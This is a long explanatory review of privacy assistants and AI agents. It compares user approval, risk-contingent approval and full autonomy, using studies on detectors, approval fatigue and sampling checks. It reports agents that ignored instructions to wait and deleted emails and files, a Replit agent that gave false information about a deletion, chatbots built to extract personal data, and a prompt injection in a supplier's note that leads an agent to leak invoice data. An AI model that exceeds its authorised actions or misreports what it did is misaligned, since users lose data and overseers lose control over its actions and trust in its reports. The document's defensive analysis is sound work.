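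Simple notification doesn't need a profile of the user. A detector running in the browser can recognise a Social Security number without knowing whose it is or what that person has decided before. This advantage shrinks as the advice becomes more personal. Liu and colleagues' assistant needed the user's answers and a list of their apps. A tool that checks each message by sending it to a company's language model discloses the message to that company.

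### Too many decisions

A user-controlled tool can make a problem easier to find, but the user still has to deal with it. *A Value-Centered Exploration of Data Privacy and Personalized Privacy Assistants* (Carter, 2022) cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take 244 hours. Even if a tool shortened each policy to a few lines, the user would still have to make a decision about every site.

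Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025) write in *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy* that overloaded people may become cynical about privacy and give up managing it, which researchers call resignation. Carter separates people who give up from those who have thought about it and are happy to share their data. Both groups may click "accept" every time, so a designer can't distinguish them by their clicks and has to ask users now and then whether they are content with the result.

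While collecting data for the profiles, Liu and colleagues sent participants one prompt a day about how often apps had used a kind of data, and participants ignored most of them. They reviewed their settings after 25% of the prompts about location, but only 12.2% of those about contacts. Prompts worked better when they gave a specific reason. Participants responded to 23.9% of those that mentioned targeted advertising and 17.8% of those that didn't.

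The best-tested remedy is to make each decision take less effort. Liu and colleagues grouped recommendations, and Nezhad and colleagues' panel had a button for anonymising. One student said he wouldn't normally anonymise anything but did so here because it was easy. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether people would still bother after several months.

Periodic summaries could make resignation worse. Xu and Li cite research showing that people are less motivated to protect information they believe is already exposed. If Peter receives a list of 560 revealing posts, he may conclude that it's too late to do anything. A shorter list with a button beside each post might help, but this still needs to be tested.

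### Advice that nobody acts on

People can notice a warning, agree with it and carry on as before. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that uses a second language model to check each chatbot reply for 14 kinds of problem, including invented facts, flattery and the handling of private information. In a two-week test with 45 users, the extension only recorded problems in the first week, then showed warnings in the second.

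Afterwards, 44 of the 45 users said the extension had made them more aware of possible harms. The table shows how they responded to flagged replies, as classified by a language model.

| User's next message | Warnings hidden | Warnings shown |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges or corrects the chatbot | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| Asks for a source | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Checks a fact | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Any of these | 8.7% | 10.8% |
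| Continues the task or changes the subject without questioning the reply | 72.1% | 64.7% |

Users challenged the chatbot more often, but the overall increase in scrutiny was not statistically significant. They may have checked some replies elsewhere, which the chat logs wouldn't show. Still, a designer who looked only at the survey would have thought the warnings worked much better than they appear to in the logs. A good way to avoid that mistake is to record problems silently for a week before turning on the warnings.

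The extension flagged 43.9% of replies in the second week, so users could easily miss a serious warning. Few of the warnings concerned privacy, and users rated only 8 of 18 of those helpful. They also came late, because the extension checked an exchange after the chatbot had answered, when the company already had the user's message.

A warning about personal data should therefore appear before the user sends the message and offer a way to fix the problem. Krsek and colleagues' participants also wanted suggestions for rewording a post, or for finding help elsewhere if posting was too risky. Nezhad and colleagues' panel appeared before sending and offered fixes, and most students used it to change something. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute this result to timing alone.

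### What the tool misses

Nezhad and colleagues designed their detector to ignore health and financial details. Four students noticed such details, or realised that the panel might not have listed all the sensitive data, but did nothing about it. Only one student looked for more details to remove. The panel displayed a warning that its list might be incomplete, so a disclaimer is a weak remedy for incomplete detection.

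A tool that finds most problems can make users less careful about the rest. One participant in Elangovan and colleagues' study felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", and another said of using chatbots afterward, "Without it, I sometimes don't think to check." A designer can look for this effect by checking a sample of messages in which the tool found nothing. If users regularly remove flagged details but leave equally sensitive unflagged ones, they are probably relying on the tool to find everything.

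Summaries have the same weakness, and they can also contain errors. Freiberger and colleagues found eight kinds of problem in PRISMe's answers, including invented statements, generic replies and wording that made a company's practices sound harmless. They then had the software base its answers on relevant passages it retrieved from the policy. When they repeated the participants' questions, the invented statements were gone. The new version also declined to answer some questions that went beyond the policy.

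This remedy keeps the answer faithful to the policy, but it can't supply information the company left out. Carter points out that a policy can overwhelm readers with true facts while staying vague about what matters.

### When advice steers

One student in Nezhad and colleagues' study saw the option to stop ChatGPT from using conversations for training and said, "I would opt out of this", but then read ChatGPT's description of the setting and left training on. Another was surprised that the panel had flagged addresses and birth dates, and decided that they must be important. Both students had full control, but on-screen text changed what they thought they should do.

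The effect can be much stronger when a chatbot is designed to produce it. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots built to extract personal information, and participants disclosed significantly more to them, even though they were free to withhold it. The most effective chatbots used social reciprocity and left users with little awareness of the risk.

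If users accept nearly all of an advisory tool's recommendations or never revisit their settings, the tool may be steering them, but good advice would have the same result. Liu and colleagues' assistant let users reject individual recommendations. In the draft, 16 people received recommendations; seven accepted all of them, seven accepted some and two accepted none. People who rejected recommendations often said that an app would lose a feature or stop working. They noticed these problems easily, but the effects of allowing too much are harder to see.

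#### Do recommendations weaken autonomy?

Carter sets out an objection based on the work of the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. Roughly, people act autonomously when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. A designer who arranges a choice so that people protect more of their data gets them to do what the designer wants, whether or not they would endorse it. Someone who would gladly share their location with a running app might refuse only because the screen made refusing the obvious choice.

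Carter replies that a personalised assistant can support the user's own intentions. If Peter has decided to keep his location private but is too tired to read each request, a well-timed reminder helps him act on that decision. Fatigue also threatens autonomy, because it leads people to act against their intentions or, if they become resigned, to stop forming any. Peter would be influenced even without the assistant, since companies design their notices to get his consent. Carter cites research in which a preselected "Agree to All" option increased consent to tracking.

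This reply is convincing only if the assistant has understood what Peter wants. In Liu and colleagues' data, 67 of the 84 people fell into one permissive profile. If five yes/no questions wrongly assign Peter to that profile, he may get no recommendations and so have no chance to disagree.

Carter also questions whether the unchanged settings are evidence of good recommendations, as Liu and colleagues took them to be. People tend to leave settings alone even when they would prefer something else. Users with the assistant weren't entirely passive, and denied another 36 permissions during the days of prompts. However, the prompts showed them which apps had been using their data, which is a reason to deny more permissions but not to reconsider an earlier denial. The 5.1% figure is compatible with both good recommendations and a tendency to leave settings alone.

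A designer could test whether a recommendation swayed users by asking some of them about the setting again, without showing them the recommendation or their earlier choice. If many gave a different answer, the recommendation had probably influenced them more than it had reflected their wishes. Carter proposed a similar occasional check that the assistant's profile still fits, but had not yet tested it. These checks would be infrequent and irregularly timed, so that they didn't push users towards a particular answer or become another notice to dismiss.

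## Half-autonomous agents: the user approves what the agent does

A half-autonomous agent does the work for Peter, whereas a user-controlled tool only gives him advice to carry out himself. He approves either every action or, with risk-contingent autonomy, only the ones that look risky.

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents on tasks across email, calendars and to-do lists, and 12 of them leaked information in more than half of the scenarios. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), many agents typically run a task from start to finish without asking for approval, and users inspect only the final result, which is too late to prevent a disclosure.

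### The parts of a risk-contingent agent

An agent that asks only about risky actions must detect each one, pause it, ask the user, and fall back on a default if nobody answers.

*PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds these parts into an add-on for agents that operate websites. A language model on the user's device looks for personal information on each page. If it finds something highly sensitive, the add-on pauses the agent until the user clicks "Allow" or "Deny". The add-on hides less sensitive details from the agent by default and lists them in a side panel, where the user can change the setting without being interrupted. The model was right 75.4% of the time on average. In a lab study, 14 people felt their privacy was less at risk with PrivWeb and didn't find it more tiring.

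The hold has to work even if the agent ignores its instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Such an instruction is only text that the model reads, so the hold has to be separate software between the agent and the email program that passes nothing on until the user approves.

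The default matters most when the agent runs unattended. In its default mode, for example, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval when nobody is there to answer, unless the user has allowed it beforehand, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* page.

### The group-chat experiment

Zhang and colleagues compared both kinds of approval with full autonomy in their 450-person experiment. Participants prepared for either a weekly meeting with two colleagues or a discussion with an aunt and a cousin about a family trip. They entered facts the agent would need, such as finished tasks or a travel budget, and three secrets, such as a debt or a doctor's appointment.

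The agent, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, then wrote five messages on each participant's behalf. Software also played the other two people, mostly from a script, and some of its lines could lead the agent to reveal private information. For example, if a colleague suggested a workshop the next day, an agent with access to the user's calendar might decline by explaining exactly what the user had planned.

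The detector ran on a different model, GPT-4o. All three versions of the agent used it and showed the same warnings about sensitive messages, so they differed only in which messages needed the user's approval.

The table shows how the other two versions compared with approving everything when the agent could read all the data.

| Measure | Risk-contingent autonomy | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy concern (1–7) | 0.79 lower | No significant difference |
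| Trust (1–7) | 0.49 higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to use the agent (1–7) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perceived control (1–5) | 0.48 higher | – |

People who approved only the risky messages felt more in control than people who approved all of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approval tires people and shifts responsibility onto them. Tiredness seems an unlikely explanation, since there were only five messages to approve. Another possibility is that a question is more reassuring if it comes only when something is wrong, because it shows that the system is looking for problems.

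The advantage did not extend to agents that had no data about their users. In this group, people with the risk-contingent version were about one point more concerned than those who approved everything. The risk-contingent agent had no personal data to leak and its detector raised no false alarms, so the agent never asked for approval and behaved just like the fully autonomous one. Zhang and colleagues correctly conclude that risk-contingent autonomy weakens the effect of data access on privacy concern, but part of the weakening comes from higher concern among people whose data the agent didn't have.

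The analysis also suggests that risk-contingent autonomy reduced concern and raised trust by making people feel more in control. But participants reported their sense of control, concern and trust in the same survey after the chat, so the experiment can't show that the feeling of control came first. Trusting the agent may instead have made people feel more in control.

### Did people notice more leaks?

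Zhang and colleagues also report that risk-contingent autonomy helped users identify leaks. Among people whose agent could read everything, 34 of the 50 with the risk-contingent version (68%) recognised that it had revealed sensitive information, compared with 31 of the 50 who approved every message (62%) and 29 of the 50 with the fully autonomous version (58%).

A difference of three people is too small to support the claim, and the paper reports no significance test for these percentages. The closest result is an estimate from the model used to explain concern and trust, in which risk-contingent autonomy raised recognition by 6 percentage points compared with approving everything. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 13-point decrease to a 24-point increase, so the true effect could be a sizeable improvement, a loss or zero.

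The measure is coarse because participants answered only one yes/no question after the chat, about whether the agent's responses had contained any sensitive information. The agents with full access had revealed an average of 2.4 of the things a participant wanted to hide, and at least one in every case. A participant who noticed one leak and missed two others still counted as having recognised the problem. Everyone with the risk-contingent version had also received at least one correct warning, yet 16 of the 50 answered "no".

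People who had to approve everything were slightly more likely to remove sensitive information. With the risk-contingent version, 34 people noticed sensitive information and 28 of them removed at least one item, which is 56% of everyone in that group. Among those who approved everything, 31 noticed it and 30 removed at least one item, or 60% of the group. This difference is also too small to mean much. The experiment is good evidence that people are more comfortable with risk-contingent autonomy when the agent has full access to their data, but not that they catch more leaks. The 68% figure is not a catch rate either, because it counts people who noticed something, not leaks they stopped.

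### When the detector misses a leak

Two of the researchers checked all 2,250 messages by hand and found 377 leaks. The detector had flagged 316 of them and raised three false alarms. Its precision, the share of warnings that were correct, was .991, and its recall, the share of leaks it found, was .838. The 61 leaks it missed were about one in six of all leaks, though fewer than 3% of all messages.

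If the detector misses a leak and Peter approves everything, he still sees the message before it goes out, though without a warning. With risk-contingent autonomy, the agent sends the message without giving him a chance to object. This happened to 21 of the 50 people whose risk-contingent agent had full access. The detector's results would have been worse if Zhang and colleagues hadn't replaced 11 participants who had a leak it missed and never received a correct warning.

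The share of leaks that a risk-contingent agent and its user stop together is

*s* = *d* × *r*,

where *d* is the detector's recall and *r* is the user's catch rate for the messages it flags. Suppose Peter would catch 60% of leaks if he reviewed every message. With a recall of .838, he would have to catch about 72% of the flagged ones just to do equally well (0.60 / 0.838 ≈ 0.72). Asking less often therefore improves protection only if it makes him considerably more attentive.

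It could also make him less careful about whatever the detector doesn't flag, as warnings can in a user-controlled tool. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) describes a related problem with details that reveal something only in combination. For example, a bus route and a school name might together reveal where Peter lived. Four reviewers searched 200 documents for such combinations, first alone and then with a model's suggestions. They found more with the suggestions, but still missed most of the combinations the model had missed.

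Newer models miss fewer leaks. Zhang and colleagues tested five of them on the same messages, three of which appear here beside the original detector:

| Detector | Leaks missed, out of 377 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (used in the experiment) | 61 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 106 |

GPT-5.5 missed the fewest, but more than a fifth of its warnings were wrong, and each wrong warning would have meant an unnecessary question for the user. DeepSeek V4 Flash is a smaller open model, so Zhang and colleagues think a detector like it could run on the user's own device without sending the messages to another company. The test was easy for all these models, though, because each profile contained only a few facts. Peter's accounts contain thousands, many of them sensitive only to him.

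### Do people stop a bad request when they see it?

Even a perfect detector leaves the decision to the user. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) asked 300 people to write a message in one of six situations, such as answering their mother's question about work. Participants then compared their own draft with an agent's version, which contained sensitive information. The researchers did not mention privacy to participants until after they had chosen.

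Of the participants, 48% either preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. Participants later rated how harmful it would be to reveal each sensitive item. Their own drafts had disclosed an average of 15.7% of the items they rated as harmful, while the versions they accepted disclosed 55.0%. That second figure drops to 38.4% if "both are good" doesn't count as accepting the agent's version.

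Some people rejected the agent's message for reasons unrelated to privacy, such as it not sounding like them. Only 28.3% both preferred their own draft and gave privacy as a reason. Another 21.3% accepted the agent's version, often because its extra detail seemed useful, but recognised the harm once it was pointed out. Users could therefore approve more leaks from an agent that writes well.

These figures don't directly measure how often users would catch a leak when asked to approve an agent's action. Zhang, Guo and Li chose only situations in which the agent leaked, and participants compared two drafts instead of approving or refusing one. Writing their own draft first may also have made participants more careful than usual.

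Yan's experiment is closer to ordinary approval. In a simulated day, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent that took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight of the necessary actions and sent the other ten to the user for approval, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

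The first group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions, the second 53.9% and the third about 40%. Asking ten questions instead of 18 did not appear to make people more careful, although Yan reports no test of the difference between the first two groups. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, because participants may have wanted the extras, which included a $12 travel insurance policy.

Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The agent read the private messages of 19 of the 35 people in this group, 17 of whom had approved it when asked. Choosing "ask" is less cautious than it looks, because it only postpones the decision. If Peter knows that he never wants an agent to send his medical letters to anyone, he should choose "never".

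People in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so a developer who relied on those reports would have missed that one design blocked a third less than another.

### Approval fatigue

People who get many approval requests may stop checking them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Claude Code users accept 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

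Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, it replaced one normal approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A command can also be harder to understand than an email to an employer. Anthropic also used the results to argue for replacing users' approval with an automatic classifier. The 5% doesn't predict how well Peter would do, but it shows how poorly approval can work. In the earlier example of an unwanted disclosure, asking is never the best choice when the catch rate is below 11%.

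Users who tire of approval prompts also turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, automatic approval played a part, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. Some users accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session.

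*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer's attention is limited, so an agent that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks selectively. This seems right for large jobs. But Yan found no benefit from cutting 18 questions to 10, while Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50. If an agent sends only a few messages a day, asking about all of them may be safer than relying on a detector. But Peter is unlikely to read the last hundred requests carefully if the agent asks about each of 560 posts.

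Users might not notice their attention slipping. In the 12-person study reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users could describe how their oversight weakened but didn't necessarily recognise it while it was happening. The agent can't tell from their answers either. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving instead of growing trust.

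*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, found that users of commercial agents usually have to choose between constant permission requests and an AI safeguard they cannot always control.

### What a useful request contains

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of an approval request matters in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into report.csv, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so a plain request doesn't reveal the problem.

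Eighty volunteers used one of four kinds of request. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions.

| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
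| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but after statistical adjustment the difference could be anything from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Real users see harmful requests much less often than these volunteers did, so they have less reason to be suspicious.

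Suppose Peter's agent is about to email his employer about an absence and attach a letter from his doctor. A good approval request would name the recipient, show the sentence in the letter that gives his diagnosis, and quote his earlier instruction not to share health information at work. "Send email to HR?" is a poor request because it leaves out these details. The request should also tell him that he can't take the email back. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise recommends showing in the prompt whether an action can be undone.

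These details must come from a record of what the agent is about to do, not from the agent's summary, which may leave out something important. Hossain and colleagues also recommend checking again if the action changes after the user has reviewed it. Peter's approval of one attachment shouldn't cover another that the agent adds later.

Telling users whose privacy is at stake also helps. Zhang, Guo and Li showed participants the type of information, the recipient and the people affected after they had chosen a message. The share who mentioned privacy among their concerns about the agent rose from 15.3% before the task to 36.7% afterwards. Participants had also just rated the harm of each disclosure, which may explain part of the increase. An approval request can show the same three facts before the message is sent, while the user can still act on them.

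#### Fewer questions, grouped sensibly

At the speeds in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 100 short requests would take about 27 minutes and 100 detailed ones about 55. Detailed requests are therefore practical only if the agent makes few of them, for example by grouping similar items.

The best available evidence for grouping approvals is indirect. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may look more closely at a plan because it shows the whole task, or they may have more reasons to dislike one. None of these studies tested whether people catch more privacy mistakes when they approve items in groups.

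A sensible group contains items with the same kind of data, the same recipient and the same action. Ten holiday pictures that the agent wants to hide can share one question, as long as Peter can see all ten and remove any of them. A picture of his passport shouldn't be in that group. The agent should ask separately about each disclosure that he can't take back, because if they were grouped, one careless click would release them all.

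#### Refusals and missing answers

If Peter doesn't answer, the agent should not share the information. Treating silence as consent would make the agent fully autonomous whenever he was asleep. The agent may act without an answer only to take a protective action, such as hiding a post, that he can undo and has agreed to in advance.

*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies permission. If Peter refuses to attach the doctor's letter, the agent might type the diagnosis into the email instead. The software that enforces the hold should therefore keep the information, not just the file, from reaching that recipient.

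#### Testing the requests

An approval request that people like or answer quickly may still fail to protect them. The interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Watching the agent work isn't a reliable substitute for approval requests. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed what it did.

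Developers should measure how often users catch requests they should refuse. With the user's agreement, they can occasionally insert a harmless fake request, much as Anthropic did with its testers. They should do this both at the start of a session and late in a long one. If Peter approves a fake request to send his address to a stranger, the agent should stop asking for approval that day and save the remaining decisions for when he is rested.

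## Fully autonomous agents: limits, checks and undoing mistakes

Peter could also skip the approval requests and let the agent finish the job alone. Nobody confirms the individual changes a fully autonomous agent makes, so its user has to set limits before it starts and look for mistakes afterwards. How much the user has to check depends on whether the agent follows a fixed rule or infers what the user would want.

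### Fixed rules and inferred wishes

The History Sweeper follows a fixed rule. If Peter sets it to delete his search history every 30 days, he can work out in advance what will be gone on any date. The rule may still be bad, for example if it deletes searches he needs for a tax return. But the mistake is the same every time, so he can spot it after a few deletions and change the rule.

Xu and Li's Dynamic Privacy Preference Agent has to infer which posts a user's preference covers. Suppose Peter tells it that he now wants to keep his family out of public view. The agent must decide whether that includes a birthday picture with his sister or a joke about his father's cooking, and it may treat two similar posts differently. Even after twenty correct decisions, the next may be wrong. A new version of the language model may also decide differently even though Peter's wishes haven't changed, so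 he has to keep checking.

A language model can produce unpredictable results even on a simple task. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, used Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. An ordinary page-numbering program has no function for deleting files. Ordinary software should do any job that a fixed rule can handle, and a language model should at most help Peter write the rule.

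### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object to such agents altogether. Applied to personal data, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. An agent that acts for people without asking needs to know a lot about them and to reach many of their accounts. Connecting the accounts makes any leak worse.
2. The language models behind agents make mistakes and give inconsistent results. In a long task, one mistake leads to others, and steps that are harmless separately can do harm together.
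3. The more control people give up, the more of these mistakes happen where nobody can stop them. People are also more likely to trust a wrong result from a system that is usually right.
4. An agent that can write and run its own code can do things its developers never foresaw, which may include getting around the limits they set.
5. Full autonomy has no clear benefit, and agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

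The conclusion is narrower than the title suggests, because Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy by the ability in the fourth premise. An agent that can only read, list and hide posts isn't fully autonomous in their sense, even if it runs unattended for a year. They would call it a "multi-step agent", the fourth of their five levels, because the system chooses which functions to use but people decide which functions exist. Their conclusion therefore doesn't rule out Xu and Li's fully autonomous tools. It would apply if Peter gave the job to a programming agent that can write a script and run it on his accounts.

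The first three premises matter for any privacy agent. The first is true, but it is mainly a reason to limit access, since a half-autonomous agent that reads the whole mailbox also has too much information. The second has plenty of support, including high leak rates in tests such as *AgentCIScope*. But Mitchell and colleagues based their analysis on existing research, product descriptions and news reports, and didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. They give good reasons to expect the risk to grow with autonomy, but don't show how fast.

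The fifth premise seems to conflict with the paper's finding that more autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient. The premise makes more sense if most of those benefits arrive before the last level of autonomy. This is true for Peter, who gains a lot from an agent that can hide hundreds of posts without him, but little from letting it write code for actions he never listed.

### The case from volume

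The third premise assumes that people who keep control use it. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

That case involved a single high-stakes alarm, whereas Peter would be reviewing 560 changes, most of them trivial. After 50 or more approval prompts, Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of clearly dangerous commands. If 20 of the 560 changes were wrong and Peter did no better than the testers, he would stop about one of them and approve the other 19.

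Feng and colleagues add that involving the user can make the result worse if the information is too complex for the user to follow. That could happen if Peter had to judge whether 300 scattered posts together reveal where he lives. They also think developing fully autonomous agents may be justified in a closed environment, where nothing the agent does affects the outside world. Sorting a copy of Peter's posts before changing anything comes close to such an environment.

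The volume argument is strongest for large numbers of small changes that the user can undo. Approving items one by one is a weak safeguard at that scale, but Peter can still supervise the agent by limiting its actions and checking a sample of its work. For disclosures and permanent deletions, Mitchell and colleagues have the better argument, since one mistake can outweigh hundreds of correct decisions. These actions are often rare enough to review properly. If the agent makes five requests a month to send someone Peter's personal information, he has time to read them all.

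### What went wrong in 2026

Large jobs also create their own risk. Yan's example of an agent that ignored the instruction to "confirm before acting" comes from Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives her account of the February incident. She had asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

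Her real inbox was much larger. Yue says its size triggered compaction, in which an agent compresses earlier material because its model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. OpenClaw lost her instruction to wait and deleted hundreds of emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer and ended the processes there.

Her explanation is plausible but not certain. Before the incident, she had removed the instructions to "be proactive" that she found in the agent's files, but said she might have missed something. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026), a *Fortune* article that also covers the case, quotes a speaker who said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. Neither article reports whether Yue got any of the emails back.

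Yue had authorized the agent only to give advice, but it acted as if it were fully autonomous. That limit existed only as a sentence in the conversation. Afterwards, the agent saved a rule in its memory that it must get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule may last longer than a chat message, but it is still text that the model has to follow. If the agent has no permission to delete, it can't delete anything, even if it loses its instructions.

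The case also weakens the volume argument, because the huge inboxes people have the most reason to delegate are also more likely to trigger compaction. Peter should therefore test the agent on his full, real accounts while it has read-only access. He can also divide the job into small batches and have the software repeat the full instructions with each one.

Baude recovered his files through the storage service Dropbox, but many people would not be so lucky. In another case, the loss may be permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air. Those files weren't personal data, but family photographs are just as hard to replace.

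Mistakes can also happen quickly. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, an agent would delete Peter's 2,000 posts in about four seconds. These cases became news because they went badly, so they don't show how often unattended agents fail.

### What to put in place first

The agent needs a short list of permitted actions, which for Peter might be reading, listing and hiding posts. Separate software should block everything else and limit the number of changes per day. With a cap of 50, hiding 560 posts takes 12 days, but a misunderstanding can affect at most 50 posts before Peter's next daily check.

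That software should also keep a log, because an agent's own account of its actions can be false. According to Windows Central, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a code base in 2025 and then gave false information about it. The log should record which post changed, when, and who could see it before and after.

The record of changes should also identify the agent that made each one. Kochar and colleagues point out that agents can pass tasks to other agents, while the user typically knows only the first. Without a record of which agent acted and for whom, it is hard to assign responsibility. Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California whom Ahmed quotes, wants audits that follow the whole chain of agents. Otherwise, companies can blame the algorithm, which she calls "accountability laundering".

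Peter won't read 560 log entries, so the log should begin with a summary and the most unusual changes, such as a hidden post with many comments. The log is sensitive, since it lists everything he wanted to hide. He should keep it on his own device and delete it once he no longer needs it to undo changes.

The stop control has to work outside the conversation, because the agent might not follow a message saying "stop". It should cut off the agent's access to the accounts, and Peter should be able to use it from his phone. Fewer than half of the products in Kochar and colleagues' audit had a documented way to revoke an agent's access and clear its working state. Even a good stop control is too slow if an agent can delete everything in four seconds, which is another reason for the daily cap.

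#### Hiding first and deleting later

If Peter wants to delete posts, the agent should first hide them for, say, 30 days, so he has time to notice that something is missing and restore it. He shouldn't rely on the platform's own recovery service for this. Google gives administrators 25 days to recover a user's messages, but they can't recover drafts or deleted labels (*Restore a user's permanently deleted email*).

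When the wait ends, an agent following a fixed rule that Peter set can delete the post automatically, because he has already decided what should go. An agent that inferred he would want the post deleted should keep it hidden until he confirms. Otherwise, if he doesn't respond, the agent could permanently delete a post he wanted to keep.

Waiting to delete hidden posts is risky because the platform still holds them and could leak or use them. If a post reveals a current password, Peter should change the password immediately rather than rely on hiding or deleting the post.

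#### When permission should run out

An agent's permission to act alone shouldn't be permanent. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy an agent is allowed. A certificate would need renewal if the agent's tools or environment changed. Peter can apply the same idea without a certificate by retesting the agent whenever it gets a new model or tool, or when a platform changes its settings.

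The agent should also check regularly, perhaps every six months, whether his wishes have changed. It should show him several posts it has hidden and several it has left public, and ask whether he still agrees, because "Have your preferences changed?" is too vague to be much use. If he doesn't answer, the agent should stop making changes.

### Checking a sample

An agent that infers its user's wishes needs a sampling check as well. Peter can draw 300 of the 2,000 posts at random and decide whether each should be public or hidden before he looks at the agent's decision, so that it doesn't influence him. At 15 seconds a post, the check takes 75 minutes.

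Suppose he finds no mistakes. If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance of drawing 300 posts without a mistake is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

Peter can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A quick way to get nearly the same answer is to divide 3 by the number of posts checked. But 1% of 2,000 is 20, so a perfect sample still allows up to about 20 wrong decisions. (The exact limit is 18, because the sample includes a sizeable share of the posts.)

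| Mistakes found in 300 posts | Upper limit for the error rate | Possible wrong decisions in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | About 20 |
| 1 | 1.6% | About 31 |
| 3 | 2.6% | About 51 |

Whether 20 mistakes are acceptable depends on what they are. Hiding 20 party pictures that Peter would have left public is a minor nuisance, but leaving his address visible in 20 posts is a serious failure.

The calculation also assumes that Peter notices every mistake in the sample. If he notices only 68% of them and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be about 1.5%, or 29 wrong decisions. A random sample can also miss rare cases. If only five of the 2,000 posts mention his health, there is about a 44% chance that the sample of 300 will include none of them. Peter should therefore check every post in a small, sensitive category and use random samples for the rest.

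If he finds a mistake, he should look for others like it before going on. The agent may have misunderstood one word in his instructions and made the same error in 40 posts. After correcting the agent, he needs to check a new sample, because the old one only shows decisions it made before the correction. He should finish all this while the posts are only hidden.

### Approval by a classifier

In 2026, some products began replacing the user's approval with an automatic check. Starting August 14, Anthropic made its "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. On October 22, it announced that the mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. OpenAI's programming agent Codex also has a permission mode called Auto-review.

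In auto mode, Claude can carry out low-risk actions, such as reading files, without a check. A classifier, a second language model, checks riskier ones. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision and then rechecks any action it flagged. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

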